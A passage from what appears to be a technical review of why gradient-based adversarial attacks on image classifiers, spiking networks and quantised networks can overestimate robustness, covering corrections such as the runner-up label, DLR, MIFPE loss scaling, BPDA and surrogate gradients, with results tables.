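The runner-up gave the lowest accuracy in every row, tying with $T = 10$ in one. Under FGSM at 8/255, surviving test images fell from 1,404 to 308. Under PGD with an $L_2$ budget of 1.0, they fell from 382 to 3, so almost all of plain PGD's 3.82 percent was overestimation. Dividing by 50 (not shown in the table) gave results very close to dividing by 100. This fits the limiting behaviour, since the probabilities are already nearly even at $T = 50$.

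In the FGSM rows, the corrected attack had the advantage of an extra attempt. The runner-up figures at 4/255 reappear in Lee and Chandrakasan's comparison of architectures, where the correction runs only on images that survived the plain attack, so an image has to withstand two attempts. For R-FGSM and PGD, the plain attack gets extra random starts to match. FGSM has no randomness, so repeating it would change nothing, and its baseline gets only one attempt. Some of FGSM's improvement could therefore come from trying any second direction. The PGD result at an $L_2$ budget of 1.0 is better evidence for the correction itself, because it compares the correction with another random start.

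The equal number of attempts also explains why some corrected figures are higher than the plain ones. With R-FGSM at 4/255, for instance, a fresh random start broke more images than dividing the logits did. At this budget R-FGSM has only 2/255 left for its gradient step, and a more accurate gradient probably cannot make up for such a short step.

### Results on other architectures

The runner-up correction also lowered accuracy on seven other networks, all trained without explicit regularisation. Each cell in the next table shows accuracy under the plain attack and then after the correction, at 4/255 in $L_\infty$.

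| Dataset | Network | FGSM | R-FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Simple | 19.50 → 10.79 | 29.81 → 29.11 | 2.55 → 1.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | Simple-BN | 28.66 → 9.93 | 28.39 → 19.03 | 6.26 → 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28 | 21.90 → 11.34 | 20.79 → 13.46 | 0.02 → 0 |
| SVHN | Simple-BN | 28.60 → 23.81 | 43.36 → 42.21 | 2.80 → 2.59 |
| SVHN | WideResNet-28 | 49.74 → 45.46 | 58.22 → 57.04 | 4.06 → 3.73 |
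| TinyImageNet | VGG-11 | 11.32 → 7.44 | 20.16 → 16.56 | 7.94 → 4.10 |
| TinyImageNet | VGG-11 with batch normalisation | 4.16 → 3.22 | 11.68 → 10.70 | 0.64 → 0.48 |
| TinyImageNet | WideResNet-50 | 19.78 → 3.36 | 23.40 → 9.86 | 2.02 → 0.40 |

Under plain PGD, Simple-BN seems more robust than Simple on CIFAR-10, with an adversarial accuracy of 6.26 percent compared with 2.55 percent. After the correction, the order reverses: Simple-BN falls to 0.10 percent and Simple to 1.68 percent. An evaluator who relied on plain PGD would have wrongly concluded that batch normalisation improved robustness, when the higher accuracy came from the attack's failure.

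Batch normalisation does not always make near-zero loss worse. On TinyImageNet, the correction lowered VGG-11's accuracy under FGSM by 3.88 points without batch normalisation and by only 0.94 with it. The size of the correction also varies with the dataset. It lowered WideResNet-28's accuracy under FGSM by 10.56 points on CIFAR-10 but by 4.28 on SVHN.

On SVHN, WideResNet-28 still has an accuracy of 45.46 percent under corrected FGSM, but only 4.06 percent under plain PGD. Most of the images that survive corrected FGSM therefore do have adversarial examples, and FGSM misses them for some reason other than near-zero loss.

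### How much of the gain is arithmetic

All five corrections tested on the Simple network give the attack a gradient large enough for single precision, yet accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 ranges from 3.08 percent with the runner-up class to 6.52 percent with the least likely class. Rounding alone doesn't explain that difference, so the gradient's direction matters as well.

The choice of target class matters more at the smaller budget. At 8/255, targeting the least likely class, which is usually a poor target, gained 7.52 points, compared with 10.96 for the runner-up. Most of the improvement at that budget seems to come from having almost any usable gradient. At 4/255, the least likely class gained only 1.88 points, compared with 8.71 for the runner-up. A small perturbation can cross only a nearby decision boundary, and the boundary with the runner-up is more likely to be close enough.

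When margins are large, the runner-up label often gives almost the same direction as cross-entropy would in exact arithmetic, so it is not necessarily a better one. If the runner-up's logit leads the next wrong class's by 3, the exact cross-entropy gradient already gives the runner-up most of the weight. Using the runner-up label then restores the direction that rounding had spoiled, whereas dividing the logits restores a gradient with a different mixture of classes. The runner-up label differs much from exact cross-entropy only when several wrong classes are close together, because it then concentrates on one of them.

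That concentration helps against some networks but not others. Yu and Xu attacked a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. Its margins were all below 10, so rounding changed the single-precision gradient by about a tenth of a percent at most. Yet a loss that uses only the correct class and the runner-up reduced the network's accuracy to 53.94 percent, compared with 55.21 under cross-entropy. Nearly all of that difference must come from the better direction. On a network from another defence, YOPO, the same change of loss weakened the attack, and accuracy rose from 46.05 to 47.02 percent.

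### The Carlini-Wagner margin loss

The loss in that comparison comes from Carlini and Wagner's 2017 attack, and it works on the logits directly:

$$\ell_{CW} = \max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t$$

The loss $z_s - z_t$ is negative while the network classifies the image correctly and positive once a wrong class has the highest logit, so its sign shows whether the attack has succeeded. Its gradient, $\nabla_x (z_s - z_t)$, is the direction that using the runner-up label approximates for confident images. Because the loss contains no exponentials, its gradient does not round to zero as the margin grows.

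Carlini and Wagner used the loss in an attack with no fixed budget, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Lee and Chandrakasan ran this attack on two Simple networks, one trained with weight decay and one without. The attack succeeded on every image with the logit-based objective, but with an objective based on cross-entropy its success rate fell to 88.62 percent on the network trained without weight decay and 93.41 percent on the other. The images it failed on had a cross-entropy loss of zero.

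The cross-entropy objective caused all of the failures. When an attack with a fixed budget fails, there may be no adversarial example within that budget, but this attack had no such limit, and the logit-based version had already found an adversarial example for every image.

Success rates under the cross-entropy objective also ranked the two networks in the wrong order, making the network without weight decay seem harder to fool. The successful attack needed an average $L_2$ perturbation of 0.188 for that network and 0.214 for the one with weight decay, so the network without weight decay was slightly easier to fool.

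The loss has two weaknesses. First, it still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein point out that a defender could in principle rescale them so extremely that the gradient disappears again, though the logits would have to be small enough to underflow, which is unlikely with ordinary training. Second, and more of a problem in practice, the loss uses only one wrong class at a time, and its gradient changes abruptly whenever a different class becomes the runner-up. An iterated attack can then alternate between two classes without reaching either.

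### The difference-of-logits ratio

Croce and Hein removed the dependence on scale by dividing the margin by another gap between logits. If $z_{\pi_1} \ge z_{\pi_2} \ge z_{\pi_3}$ are the three largest logits, their difference-of-logits ratio, or DLR, is

$$\ell_{DLR} = -\frac{z_t - \max_{i \neq t} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Multiplying every logit by a positive constant, or adding the same number to each, leaves the ratio unchanged. For a correctly classified image it lies between −1 and 0, and it becomes positive only when the label is wrong. A version aimed at a chosen class $k$ uses a fourth logit:

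$$\ell_{DLR}^{(k)} = -\frac{z_t - z_k}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})}$$

Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 models trained to resist $L_\infty$ attacks. Under PGD with momentum (which carries part of each step into the next), average accuracy was 54.84 percent with cross-entropy, 50.42 with the Carlini-Wagner loss and 50.47 with DLR. APGD lowered these averages to 54.00, 49.46 and 48.53. DLR's main advantage was reliability. On individual models, the Carlini-Wagner loss was up to 21 percent worse than DLR and never more than 5 percent better. On models trained for $L_2$ robustness, the choice of loss made little difference.

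Division has a side effect that the gradient makes visible. For a correctly classified image, write $m = z_t - z_{\pi_2}$ for the margin, $b = z_t - z_{\pi_3}$ for the gap to the third logit, and $r = m/b$. Then

$$\nabla_x\, \ell_{DLR} = \frac{1}{b}\, \nabla_x \big( z_{\pi_2} - (1 - r)\, z_t - r\, z_{\pi_3} \big)$$

Suppose the three largest logits are 20, 2 and 0, which gives $r = 0.9$. The attack raises the runner-up's logit with a weight of 1 and lowers the third logit with a weight of 0.9, but lowers the correct logit with a weight of only 0.1. If the second and third logits were tied, the correct logit's weight would be 0. The loss can therefore rise because the gap between the second and third logits widens, without the image getting much closer to being misclassified. This is most likely when the margin is large, because $r$ is then close to 1. DLR therefore solves the rounding problem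 on confident networks, but an attack that uses it can start in a poor direction.

DLR also fails with two classes, because there is no third logit for the denominator. Using the second logit instead would make the ratio −1 for every correctly classified image, so its gradient would be zero. Mahmood and colleagues met this problem with their classifiers of marked and blank ballot bubbles. They modified DLR for two classes and describe the result as an untargeted version of Carlini and Wagner's loss, the logit-based loss that reduced one ResNet-20's accuracy to zero at budgets where cross-entropy left it above 60 percent. With two classes, using only the correct logit and the runner-up discards nothing. Lee and Chandrakasan's runner-up label also works with two classes without modification.

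### Cross-entropy first, then DLR

The 2026 conference paper *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, by Al-Najjar and Jelasity, suggests that cross-entropy is the better loss for starting an attack and DLR for continuing it. They changed the loss partway through APGD. Variant A uses cross-entropy in the initialisation phase, which computes a gradient before the main loop begins, and DLR from then on. Variant B reverses the order.

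Variant A+ adds a few steps before the DLR phase. At each step, the attack finds the image's current tenth most likely class and pushes the image away from it. It switches to ordinary DLR when that class starts to change less between steps. Al-Najjar and Jelasity chose this rank without a systematic search and say that the choice deserves further analysis.

The table gives accuracy in percent for robustly trained WideResNet-28-10 networks at 8/255, after 100 steps. The last column is for an attack that takes more compute and uses the DLR loss to target several classes in turn.

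| Dataset | Cross-entropy | DLR | Variant A | Variant A+ | Variant B | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.28 | 68.23 | 67.67 | 67.44 | 69.55 | 67.29 |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.06 | 39.59 | 39.00 | 38.94 | 43.01 | 38.81 |
| SVHN | 68.27 | 66.21 | 65.11 | 64.72 | 67.51 | 64.02 |
| TinyImageNet | 37.43 | 32.52 | 31.44 | 31.40 | 36.45 | 31.28 |

Changing the loss only in the initialisation phase lowered accuracy by 0.56 to 1.10 points compared with using DLR throughout. The remaining improvement over DLR was mostly small, but Variant A+ came within 0.7 points of the targeted attack on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, Variant A+ took 275 seconds, compared with 1,938 for the targeted attack.

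Al-Najjar and Jelasity attribute the result to cross-entropy's strong initial gradients and DLR's more stable optimisation. The small weight that DLR gives to the correct logit at large margins may also contribute. But all their networks were robustly trained. On a conventionally trained network with a near-zero loss, the initial cross-entropy gradient could be useless, and Variant A would have to recover during the DLR phase. Starting with the runner-up label would be safer on such a network, but they did not test that combination.

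### Rescaling by the current margin

Yu and Xu kept cross-entropy and replaced the fixed divisor with one that follows the image's margin. They call the loss MIFPE, for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors":

$$\ell_{MIFPE} = \ell\Big(\frac{\tau}{\bar m}\, z,\; t\Big)$$

Here $\bar m$ is the current logit margin, and $\tau$, which Yu and Xu set to about 1, is the target margin for the rescaled logits. The bar means that the attack treats $\bar m$ as a constant when it differentiates. Otherwise, the rescaled margin would always equal $\tau$. With two classes, the loss would then be constant and have no gradient, like a DLR with the second logit in its denominator.

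The forward pass supplies the margin, so MIFPE needs no extra back-propagation. It also removes the need to choose $T$ for each network, because it divides each image's logits by that image's own margin, whether that is 18.73 or 10,000. The rescaled margin is therefore always 1. The results on the Simple network fit this choice reasonably well. At the mean failed margin, $T = 10$ gives a rescaled margin of 1.87 and worked better than $T = 100$, which gives 0.19.

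Near the decision boundary, $\bar m$ falls below 1 and the loss enlarges the logits instead of shrinking them. This concentrates the gradient on the nearest wrong class.

With 100 iterations, MIFPE beat cross-entropy, the Carlini-Wagner loss and DLR on every model that Yu and Xu tested. On the CIFAR-10 models with an $L_\infty$ budget, it came within 0.6 points of the lowest known accuracy, which RobustBench found using a sequence of attacks with at least 4,900 iterations. On MNIST the gap reached 3.8 points, so even an attack with a well-scaled loss can miss many adversarial examples.

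Yu and Xu argue that MIFPE benefits from using every logit, whereas the Carlini-Wagner loss and DLR discard most of them. To test this, they scaled up the logits until the probabilities of the lower-ranked classes underflowed to zero, so that only a chosen number of logits contributed to the gradient. The attack grew stronger as more logits contributed. But including more logits also meant scaling them up less, and scale alone affects the attack, so the experiment cannot show whether the number of logits or their scale made the difference.

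The choice of $\tau = 1$ was empirical. Yu and colleagues tried to derive a better value in 2025 by bounding the relative error in the gradient. Before an untargeted attack succeeds, their bound is smallest when the scaling factor $c = \tau / \bar m$ maximises

$$g(c) = c\,\big(1 - p_t^{(c)}\big)$$

where $p_t^{(c)}$ is the probability of the correct class after multiplying the logits by $c$. A small $c$ shrinks the first factor and a large $c$ shrinks the second, so the best value lies in between. Setting the derivative to zero gives

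$$\tau^* = \frac{\bar m\, B\,(B - 1)}{-S}, \qquad B = \sum_j e^{\,c (z_j - z_t)}, \quad S = \sum_j (z_j - z_t)\, e^{\,c (z_j - z_t)}$$

The paper calls the function behind this condition linear, which seems to be a mistake because $B$ and $S$ depend on $c$. For the same reason, the formula has to be solved numerically. With two classes it reduces to $e^{\tau}(\tau - 1) = 1$, whose solution is $\tau^* \approx 1.28$. If all nine wrong classes of a ten-class network tie, the solution is about 2.10. Yu and Xu's choice of 1 was somewhat low by this criterion, but of the right order of magnitude.

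The criterion is open to doubt because the bound treats the rounding error as a fixed amount, so a smaller gradient always means a larger relative error. In floating-point arithmetic, rounding errors usually shrink along with the numbers, so multiplying a gradient by a small constant need not make it less accurate. Yu and colleagues also analyse targeted attacks and the steps after an attack has succeeded. Those later steps do not affect adversarial accuracy, since the image already counts as broken.

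In the experiments, recomputing $\tau^*$ at every step lowered accuracy by at most about 0.2 points compared with $\tau = 1$, and usually by less than 0.1. On the two ImageNet models it raised accuracy slightly. All runs used one random seed. The original MIFPE loss gave accuracies up to 0.46 points apart on the same model in the 2023 and 2025 papers, which used different step-size schedules. The advantage of $\tau^*$ is too small to separate from such differences in set-up. GAMA-PGD, a competing attack with the same number of iterations, lowered accuracy more than either version of MIFPE on two of the three CIFAR-100 models and on both ImageNet models.

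### Higher numerical precision

Yu and Xu concluded that higher floating-point precision was not a workable solution to rounding errors in the gradient, partly because it requires more computation. They ran 100 iterations of PGD in half, single and double precision, both with ordinary logits and with logits rescaled to a range of fixed margins. Accuracy under ordinary PGD hardly changed. With rescaled logits, the results followed a similar curve in all three formats, but at higher precision the gradient did not underflow until the margin was larger.

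This test used the TRADES model, which has margins below 10. Single precision already represents its gradient accurately, so double precision could barely improve it. The result shows that rounding was not the main obstacle on that network, but it is little evidence about more confident networks.

Double precision would also fail on the neural level sets network, because the network's typical margins are far above 744, the point at which even double precision underflows. Training or deliberate rescaling can always push the margins past a given format's limit, but a loss that is based on the logits or rescales them works at any ordinary margin.

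The undefended Simple network lies between these extremes. At its mean margin of 18.73 on failed attacks, single precision loses the correct-class term, but double precision would keep it. In the two-class simplification, double precision keeps the term up to a margin of about 36.7. This need not add much computation, because only the softmax and the loss require double precision. An evaluator could convert the ten logits to double precision, compute the gradient with respect to them, and carry out the rest of back-propagation in single precision.

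Running plain FGSM in this way would separate the two effects that Lee and Chandrakasan's comparison combines. If accuracy at 8/255 fell from 14.04 percent to close to 3.08 percent, rounding would explain almost all of the gain from the runner-up label. Any remaining gap would come from the change of direction or from the corrected attack's second attempt.

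## When a perturbation switches ReLU and max-pooling units

Even after the correction for near-zero loss, FGSM fails on many SVHN images where PGD finds adversarial examples. Switching may be part of the reason, because the gradient FGSM uses reflects only the units active at the original image.

### How the gradient passes through the units

Let $u$ be a ReLU unit's pre-activation, the weighted sum of its inputs. The unit's slope is 1 when $u$ is positive and 0 when $u$ is negative. Back-propagation multiplies by these slopes, so the gradient reaches the image only through units whose $u$ is positive. Max pooling passes the gradient only to the largest value in each window. Wang, Tong and He (2023) point out in *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability* that the other three positions in a two-by-two window receive no gradient.

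If a perturbation doesn't switch any ReLU on or off, or move the maximum in any max-pooling window, the logits change exactly linearly with the pixels. A unit that switches breaks this linearity.

Take a network with one pixel, $x = 0.50$, and one ReLU unit:

$$h = \max(0,\; x - 0.51), \qquad z_{\text{correct}} = 1, \qquad z_{\text{wrong}} = 100\,h$$

At the start the unit is off, so the wrong logit is 0 and the loss is 0.31. The gradient is exactly zero because a tiny change to the pixel leaves the unit off; the loss is far too large for rounding to be the cause. FGSM therefore returns the image unchanged. But brightening the pixel by 8/255, to 0.531, turns the unit on and raises the wrong logit to 2.14. The loss rises to 1.42 and the network misclassifies the image.

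The gradient can also point the wrong way. Suppose the correct logit is $1 + 10(x - 0.5)$ instead. At the start, brightening the pixel raises only the correct logit, so FGSM darkens it and fails. Brightening by the full budget would raise the correct logit to 1.31 and the wrong one to 2.14, so an adversarial example exists within the budget.

In both versions the gradient is correct at the point where FGSM computes it. A ReLU has no derivative only at $u = 0$ exactly, and a pre-activation almost never lands there. The error comes from using the gradient over a whole step. If the perturbation changes a unit's pre-activation by $\Delta$, the gap between the true change in its output and the change predicted from its slope is

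$$\max(0, u+\Delta) - \max(0, u) - \mathbf{1}[u>0]\,\Delta = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the unit does not switch} \\ |u + \Delta| & \text{if it does} \end{cases}$$

For a pooling window, the error is the difference between the new maximum and the perturbed value of the input that was previously the maximum.

Lee and Chandrakasan call this cause "innate non-differentiability", but a smooth network can have the same problem, which depends on how much the slope changes within the length of the step. Replacing the ReLU in the example with a smooth curve that bends just as sharply would give the network a derivative everywhere, but FGSM would still darken the pixel.

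### How many units switch

On the unregularised Simple network, an FGSM perturbation of 8/255 switched 7.73 percent of the ReLU units and 20.60 percent of the max-pooling units, and larger perturbations switched more.

These shares show that switching is common, but they do not measure how much error it causes. A unit that ends up barely past zero adds almost no error, while one that goes far past and feeds a large weight can change the prediction. The higher figure for max pooling may be especially misleading because neighbouring values in a window are often similar, so a small perturbation can easily change which is largest without changing the output much.

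### Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation

The correction is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues developed to break defences containing operations with no usable derivative. For a problematic layer $f^i$, the attacker chooses a differentiable function $g$ with similar outputs. The forward pass runs the real network, including $f^i$, and the backward pass replaces the derivative of $f^i$ with that of $g$.

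The simplest case is a defence that cleans up the image before classifying it. Because the cleaned image resembles the original, the attacker can treat the cleaning step as the identity function when computing the gradient. This is called the straight-through estimator. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation $g$ in the forward pass as well made the attack much weaker or useless. They also noted that BPDA can produce a more useful gradient on a network that is already differentiable, and Lee and Chandrakasan use it for this purpose.

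Their default substitute for ReLU is softplus:

$$s(u) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\big(1 + e^{\alpha u}\big), \qquad s'(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha u}}, \qquad \alpha = 2$$

For max pooling over values $u_1, \dots, u_k$, which are non-negative after a ReLU, they use $L_p$-norm pooling:

$$y = \Big(\sum_i u_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial u_i} = \Big(\frac{u_i}{y}\Big)^{p-1}, \qquad p = 5$$

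In a window containing 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, max pooling gives the four values slopes of 1, 0, 0 and 0. $L_p$ pooling with $p = 5$ gives them slopes of 0.68, 0.45, 0.04 and almost 0. As $p$ grows, $L_p$ pooling approaches max pooling.

In the one-pixel example, softplus gives the unit a slope of 0.495 at the start. The estimated slope of the wrong logit is then 49.5, which exceeds the correct logit's slope of 10, so FGSM brightens the pixel and succeeds. The attack still uses one back-propagation.

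Lee and Chandrakasan also tried two other substitutes for ReLU, CELU and ELU, which keep a slope of 1 for positive inputs. For a negative input $u$, the slope is $e^{u/2}$ for CELU with the parameter set to 2, and $e^u$ for ELU.

| Pre-activation | ReLU | Softplus | CELU | ELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
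| 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 | 1 | 1 |

Softplus reduces the slope of a unit that is barely on, which makes sense because a perturbation could turn that unit off. CELU and ELU do not reduce this slope. CELU also gives a substantial slope to units far below zero, many of which stay off regardless of the attack.

### Results on eight networks

The next table shows the effect of softplus and $L_p$ pooling on the eight networks from the near-zero-loss comparison. Each cell gives the percent accuracy under the plain attack, then after the correction, with an $L_\infty$ perturbation limit of 4/255.

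| Dataset | Network | FGSM | R-FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Simple | 19.50 → 18.41 | 29.81 → 29.17 | 2.55 → 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | Simple-BN | 28.66 → 26.92 | 28.39 → 28.05 | 6.26 → 6.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28 | 21.90 → 15.87 | 20.79 → 19.76 | 0.02 → 0.02 |
| SVHN | Simple-BN | 28.60 → 24.35 | 43.36 → 42.60 | 2.80 → 2.60 |
| SVHN | WideResNet-28 | 49.74 → 39.69 | 58.22 → 56.70 | 4.06 → 3.79 |
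| TinyImageNet | VGG-11 | 11.32 → 11.30 | 20.16 → 20.62 | 7.94 → 7.98 |
| TinyImageNet | VGG-11 with batch normalisation | 4.16 → 3.82 | 11.68 → 11.80 | 0.64 → 0.68 |
| TinyImageNet | WideResNet-50 | 19.78 → 18.24 | 23.40 → 23.48 | 2.02 → 1.58 |

FGSM gained the most, 10.05 points, on the SVHN WideResNet-28, where the correction for near-zero loss had gained only 4.28. PGD's accuracy changed by less than half a point on every network. FGSM's gains were largest on the two WideResNet-28 networks, which contain no max pooling, while VGG-11, which uses it repeatedly, hardly changed. The high rate of switching in pooling windows therefore seems to matter little.

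Lee and Chandrakasan attribute the difference between attacks to step length. R-FGSM uses half its budget on the random step, and PGD takes many small steps, so each gradient has to be accurate over a shorter distance. PGD also recomputes the gradient after every step, using the units that are on at that point. Random starts also help. In the second version of the one-pixel example, a start chosen uniformly within the budget turns the unit on about a third of the time, and PGD then moves in the right direction. The chance that five such starts all fail to turn the unit on is about 12 percent.

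Step length is probably only part of the explanation. On the CIFAR-10 WideResNet-28, FGSM with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5 and R-FGSM with a budget of 1.0 take gradient steps of the same length, but softplus lowered accuracy by 2.57 points under FGSM and by 0.29 under R-FGSM. As with the runner-up label, some of FGSM's gain may come from the corrected attack's extra attempt.

A separate experiment suggests that the better gradient does help. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) attacked ImageNet networks with one-step PGD, keeping ReLU in the forward pass and using softplus with $\alpha = 10$ in the backward pass. The budget and the step were both 4/255. The softplus gradient reduced accuracy from 16.9 to 12.9 percent on a conventionally trained ResNet-50, but only from 48.7 to 48.0 percent on an adversarially trained one. Xie and colleagues describe changing the attack's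 gradient without adding another attempt, so the four-point drop in accuracy is cleaner evidence than the FGSM column above.

### Which substitute works best

The effect of each ReLU substitute depends on whether the attack also corrects for near-zero loss. The table below gives the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 WideResNet-28 with each substitute, first alone and then together with the runner-up label. It leaves out PGD under the $L_\infty$ budgets, where plain PGD already reduces accuracy to 0.04 percent or less.

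| Attack and budget | Plain | Softplus | CELU | ELU | Runner-up label only | Runner-up and softplus | Runner-up and CELU | Runner-up and ELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, $L_\infty$, 4/255 | 21.90 | 15.87 | 21.36 | 20.06 | 11.34 | 5.94 | 11.08 | 10.58 |
| R-FGSM, $L_\infty$, 4/255 | 20.79 | 19.76 | 23.71 | 23.30 | 13.46 | 11.25 | 15.21 | 15.01 |
| FGSM, $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 17.57 | 10.93 | 15.38 | 13.83 | 7.89 | 3.36 | 6.87 | 6.01 |
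| R-FGSM, $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 5.41 | 4.43 | 7.28 | 6.50 | 2.49 | 1.30 | 3.55 | 3.27 |
| FGSM, $L_2$, 0.5 | 47.30 | 44.73 | 45.46 | 42.76 | 21.32 | 11.72 | 21.10 | 20.49 |
| R-FGSM, $L_2$, 0.5 | 45.13 | 44.11 | 46.87 | 45.29 | 27.74 | 21.93 | 30.15 | 29.40 |
| PGD, $L_2$, 0.5 | 22.58 | 21.92 | 18.15 | 15.78 | 0 | – | – | – |
| FGSM, $L_2$, 1.0 | 45.33 | 42.57 | 40.75 | 38.26 | 15.55 | 7.30 | 14.59 | 13.62 |
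| R-FGSM, $L_2$, 1.0 | 36.18 | 35.89 | 37.05 | 33.78 | 12.51 | 7.73 | 14.91 | 14.39 |
| PGD, $L_2$, 1.0 | 16.29 | 15.81 | 11.09 | 11.95 | 0 | – | – | – |

Some substitutes weaken the attack. Under R-FGSM at 4/255, CELU raised accuracy from 20.79 to 23.71 percent. The plain attack had extra random starts, so a run with CELU helped less than another random start. This may be because CELU gives a slope to units far below zero, which mixes in directions that have no effect within the budget.

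On the Simple network, the differences were smaller. The best combination of substitutes lowered accuracy under FGSM by 1.09 to 2.59 points, depending on the budget, and under PGD by at most 0.24 points. The pooling exponent rarely mattered much, except under R-FGSM with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, where accuracy was 38.85 percent with $p = 5$ and 35.67 percent with $p = 10$, compared with 39.64 percent for the plain attack.

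### Is switching a separate cause?

PGD's largest gains from a substitute are in the $L_2$ rows of the WideResNet table. At a budget of 0.5, ELU reduced accuracy from 22.58 to 15.78 percent. This is not strong evidence that switching also misleads PGD, because using the runner-up label reduced accuracy to zero at the same budget, with ordinary ReLU slopes in the backward pass. Every image that survived plain PGD therefore had an adversarial example that PGD could reach without any correction for switching.

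The ranking of the substitutes also suggests that ELU and CELU were partly compensating for near-zero loss. One of those two gave the lowest accuracy in five of the six $L_2$ rows when the attack didn't use the runner-up label, but when it did, softplus gave the lowest accuracy in every row where any images were left to break.

A substitute for ReLU can help when the loss is tiny, possibly because of how the software computes an $L_2$ step. The software divides the gradient by its length, but often sets a minimum divisor to avoid dividing by zero. A gradient shorter than that minimum therefore produces a step that is too short. CELU and ELU let more of the gradient through, which would lengthen the step, while softplus reduces the slope of units that are barely on. Lee and Chandrakasan did not test this explanation.

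For single-step attacks, switching seems to be a separate cause. Using the runner-up label reduced the WideResNet's accuracy under FGSM to 11.34 percent at 4/255, and adding softplus reduced it to 5.94 percent. At an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, softplus lowered accuracy by 2.57 points on its own and by 9.60 points when added to the runner-up label. The larger drop in combination is plausible because better ReLU slopes cannot help much while rounding corrupts the gradient at the logits. But the combined attack also makes more attempts, so these figures probably overstate the effect.

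PGD shows little sign of a separate effect on conventionally trained networks. On the Simple network with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, accuracy was 3.83 percent with the runner-up label alone and 3.90 percent with softplus added. However, Lee and Chandrakasan attribute most of the remaining overestimation on provably robust MNIST networks to non-differentiability.

Substitute slopes have a much larger effect when the attacker computes perturbations on one network and uses them against another. Wang, Tong and He replaced the slope of ReLU with that of a smooth function called SiLU, and the slope of max pooling with a softmax over each window. PGD perturbations computed on a ResNet-50 then fooled an Inception v3 network 35.36 percent of the time, up from 16.34 percent. Smoother slopes may make a perturbation less specific to the network it was computed on, so the increase does not show that PGD's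 ordinary gradient was equally poor on the ResNet-50 itself.

### Quantised activations

In a ReLU network the exact gradient usually contains some information, because many units are on. Quantised networks round activations to a limited set of values to save memory and computation, and this removes that information altogether. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) notes that the derivative of the rounding function is zero almost everywhere. More iterations of PGD cannot help if every gradient is zero, so the attacker has to use a substitute gradient or a different kind of attack.

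*QCLR* (2026), a defence for networks that recognise human actions from skeleton movement, contains a quantisation step of this kind. The evaluation used BPDA with straight-through estimators for its gradient attacks and also included a gradient-free attack.

Quantisation need not cause an overestimate if the substitute gradient is close enough. *AERIAL* (2026) tested networks that classify recordings of brain activity after rounding them to 8-bit precision. Direct attacks reduced the accuracy of two quantised versions of one network to 22.57 and 22.52 percent, and perturbations computed on the full-precision network reduced it to 22.78 and 22.70 percent. If rounding had badly masked the gradient, the transferred perturbations should have lowered accuracy more than the direct attacks did. For the version trained with quantisation-aware training, the gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.998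 with the full-precision gradient. The exact derivative of rounding could not have produced that similarity, so the attack must have bypassed that derivative. With coarser rounding, the two networks would differ more and the substitute could be less accurate.

### Spiking networks

Spiking neural networks pose a harder problem. Each neuron accumulates input in a membrane potential and emits a spike when the potential crosses a threshold. Its output is 0 or 1, so the slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold. Both training and attacks therefore need a substitute slope, which researchers in this field call a surrogate gradient. A common choice is

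$$g(u) = \frac{\alpha}{2\big[1 + (\tfrac{\pi}{2}\alpha u)^2\big]}$$

where $u$ is now the distance of the potential from the threshold and $\alpha$ sets the sharpness. A sharp surrogate resembles the true step more closely, but it is almost zero for most neurons. A broad one lets the gradient through but describes the step less accurately.

Attackers commonly reuse the surrogate from training. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that this can make a network seem more robust than it is. Its attack tries several surrogates in turn on each image until one succeeds.

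Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, adjust the sharpness for each neuron, time step and image while the attack runs. They measure how far the gradient has vanished at distance $|u|$ by the share $G$ of the surrogate's total area that lies within that distance of the threshold. Because $G$ is concave, they can keep its average below a chosen limit $A$ by setting

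$$\alpha = \frac{\omega}{\mathbb{E}\,|u|}, \qquad \omega = \frac{2}{\pi}\tan\Big(\frac{\pi A}{2}\Big)$$

The attack uses its previous steps to estimate each neuron's average distance from the threshold, $\mathbb{E}\,|u|$, and adds a small allowance for variation. The closer a neuron stays to the threshold, the sharper its surrogate. With $A = 0.87$, a neuron at its average distance gets about 4 percent of the surrogate's peak slope.

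The table compares this adaptive surrogate with the surrogate from training. It gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on adversarially trained networks at 8/255. SA-PGD is a variant of PGD that Wang and colleagues designed for inaccurate gradients.

| Dataset and network | Attack | Training surrogate | Adaptive surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard neurons | APGD | 75.38 | 84.06 |
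| CIFAR-10, standard neurons | SA-PGD | 75.11 | 88.44 |
| CIFAR-100, standard neurons | SA-PGD | 88.26 | 93.19 |
| CIFAR-10 recorded by an event camera | SA-PGD | 35.40 | 49.10 |
| CIFAR-10, parallel spiking neurons | SA-PGD | 78.62 | 98.56 |
| CIFAR-10, random spike encoding | SA-PGD | 60.64 | 62.84 |

The change was largest for the network of parallel spiking neurons, which do not reset after a spike. This network labeled 77.37 percent of clean images correctly. If the attack success rates count only those images, its adversarial accuracy was about 16.5 percent with the training surrogate and 1.1 percent with the adaptive one. With random spike encoding, the gain was small, and an older method called HART did slightly better, with a success rate of 63.60 percent.

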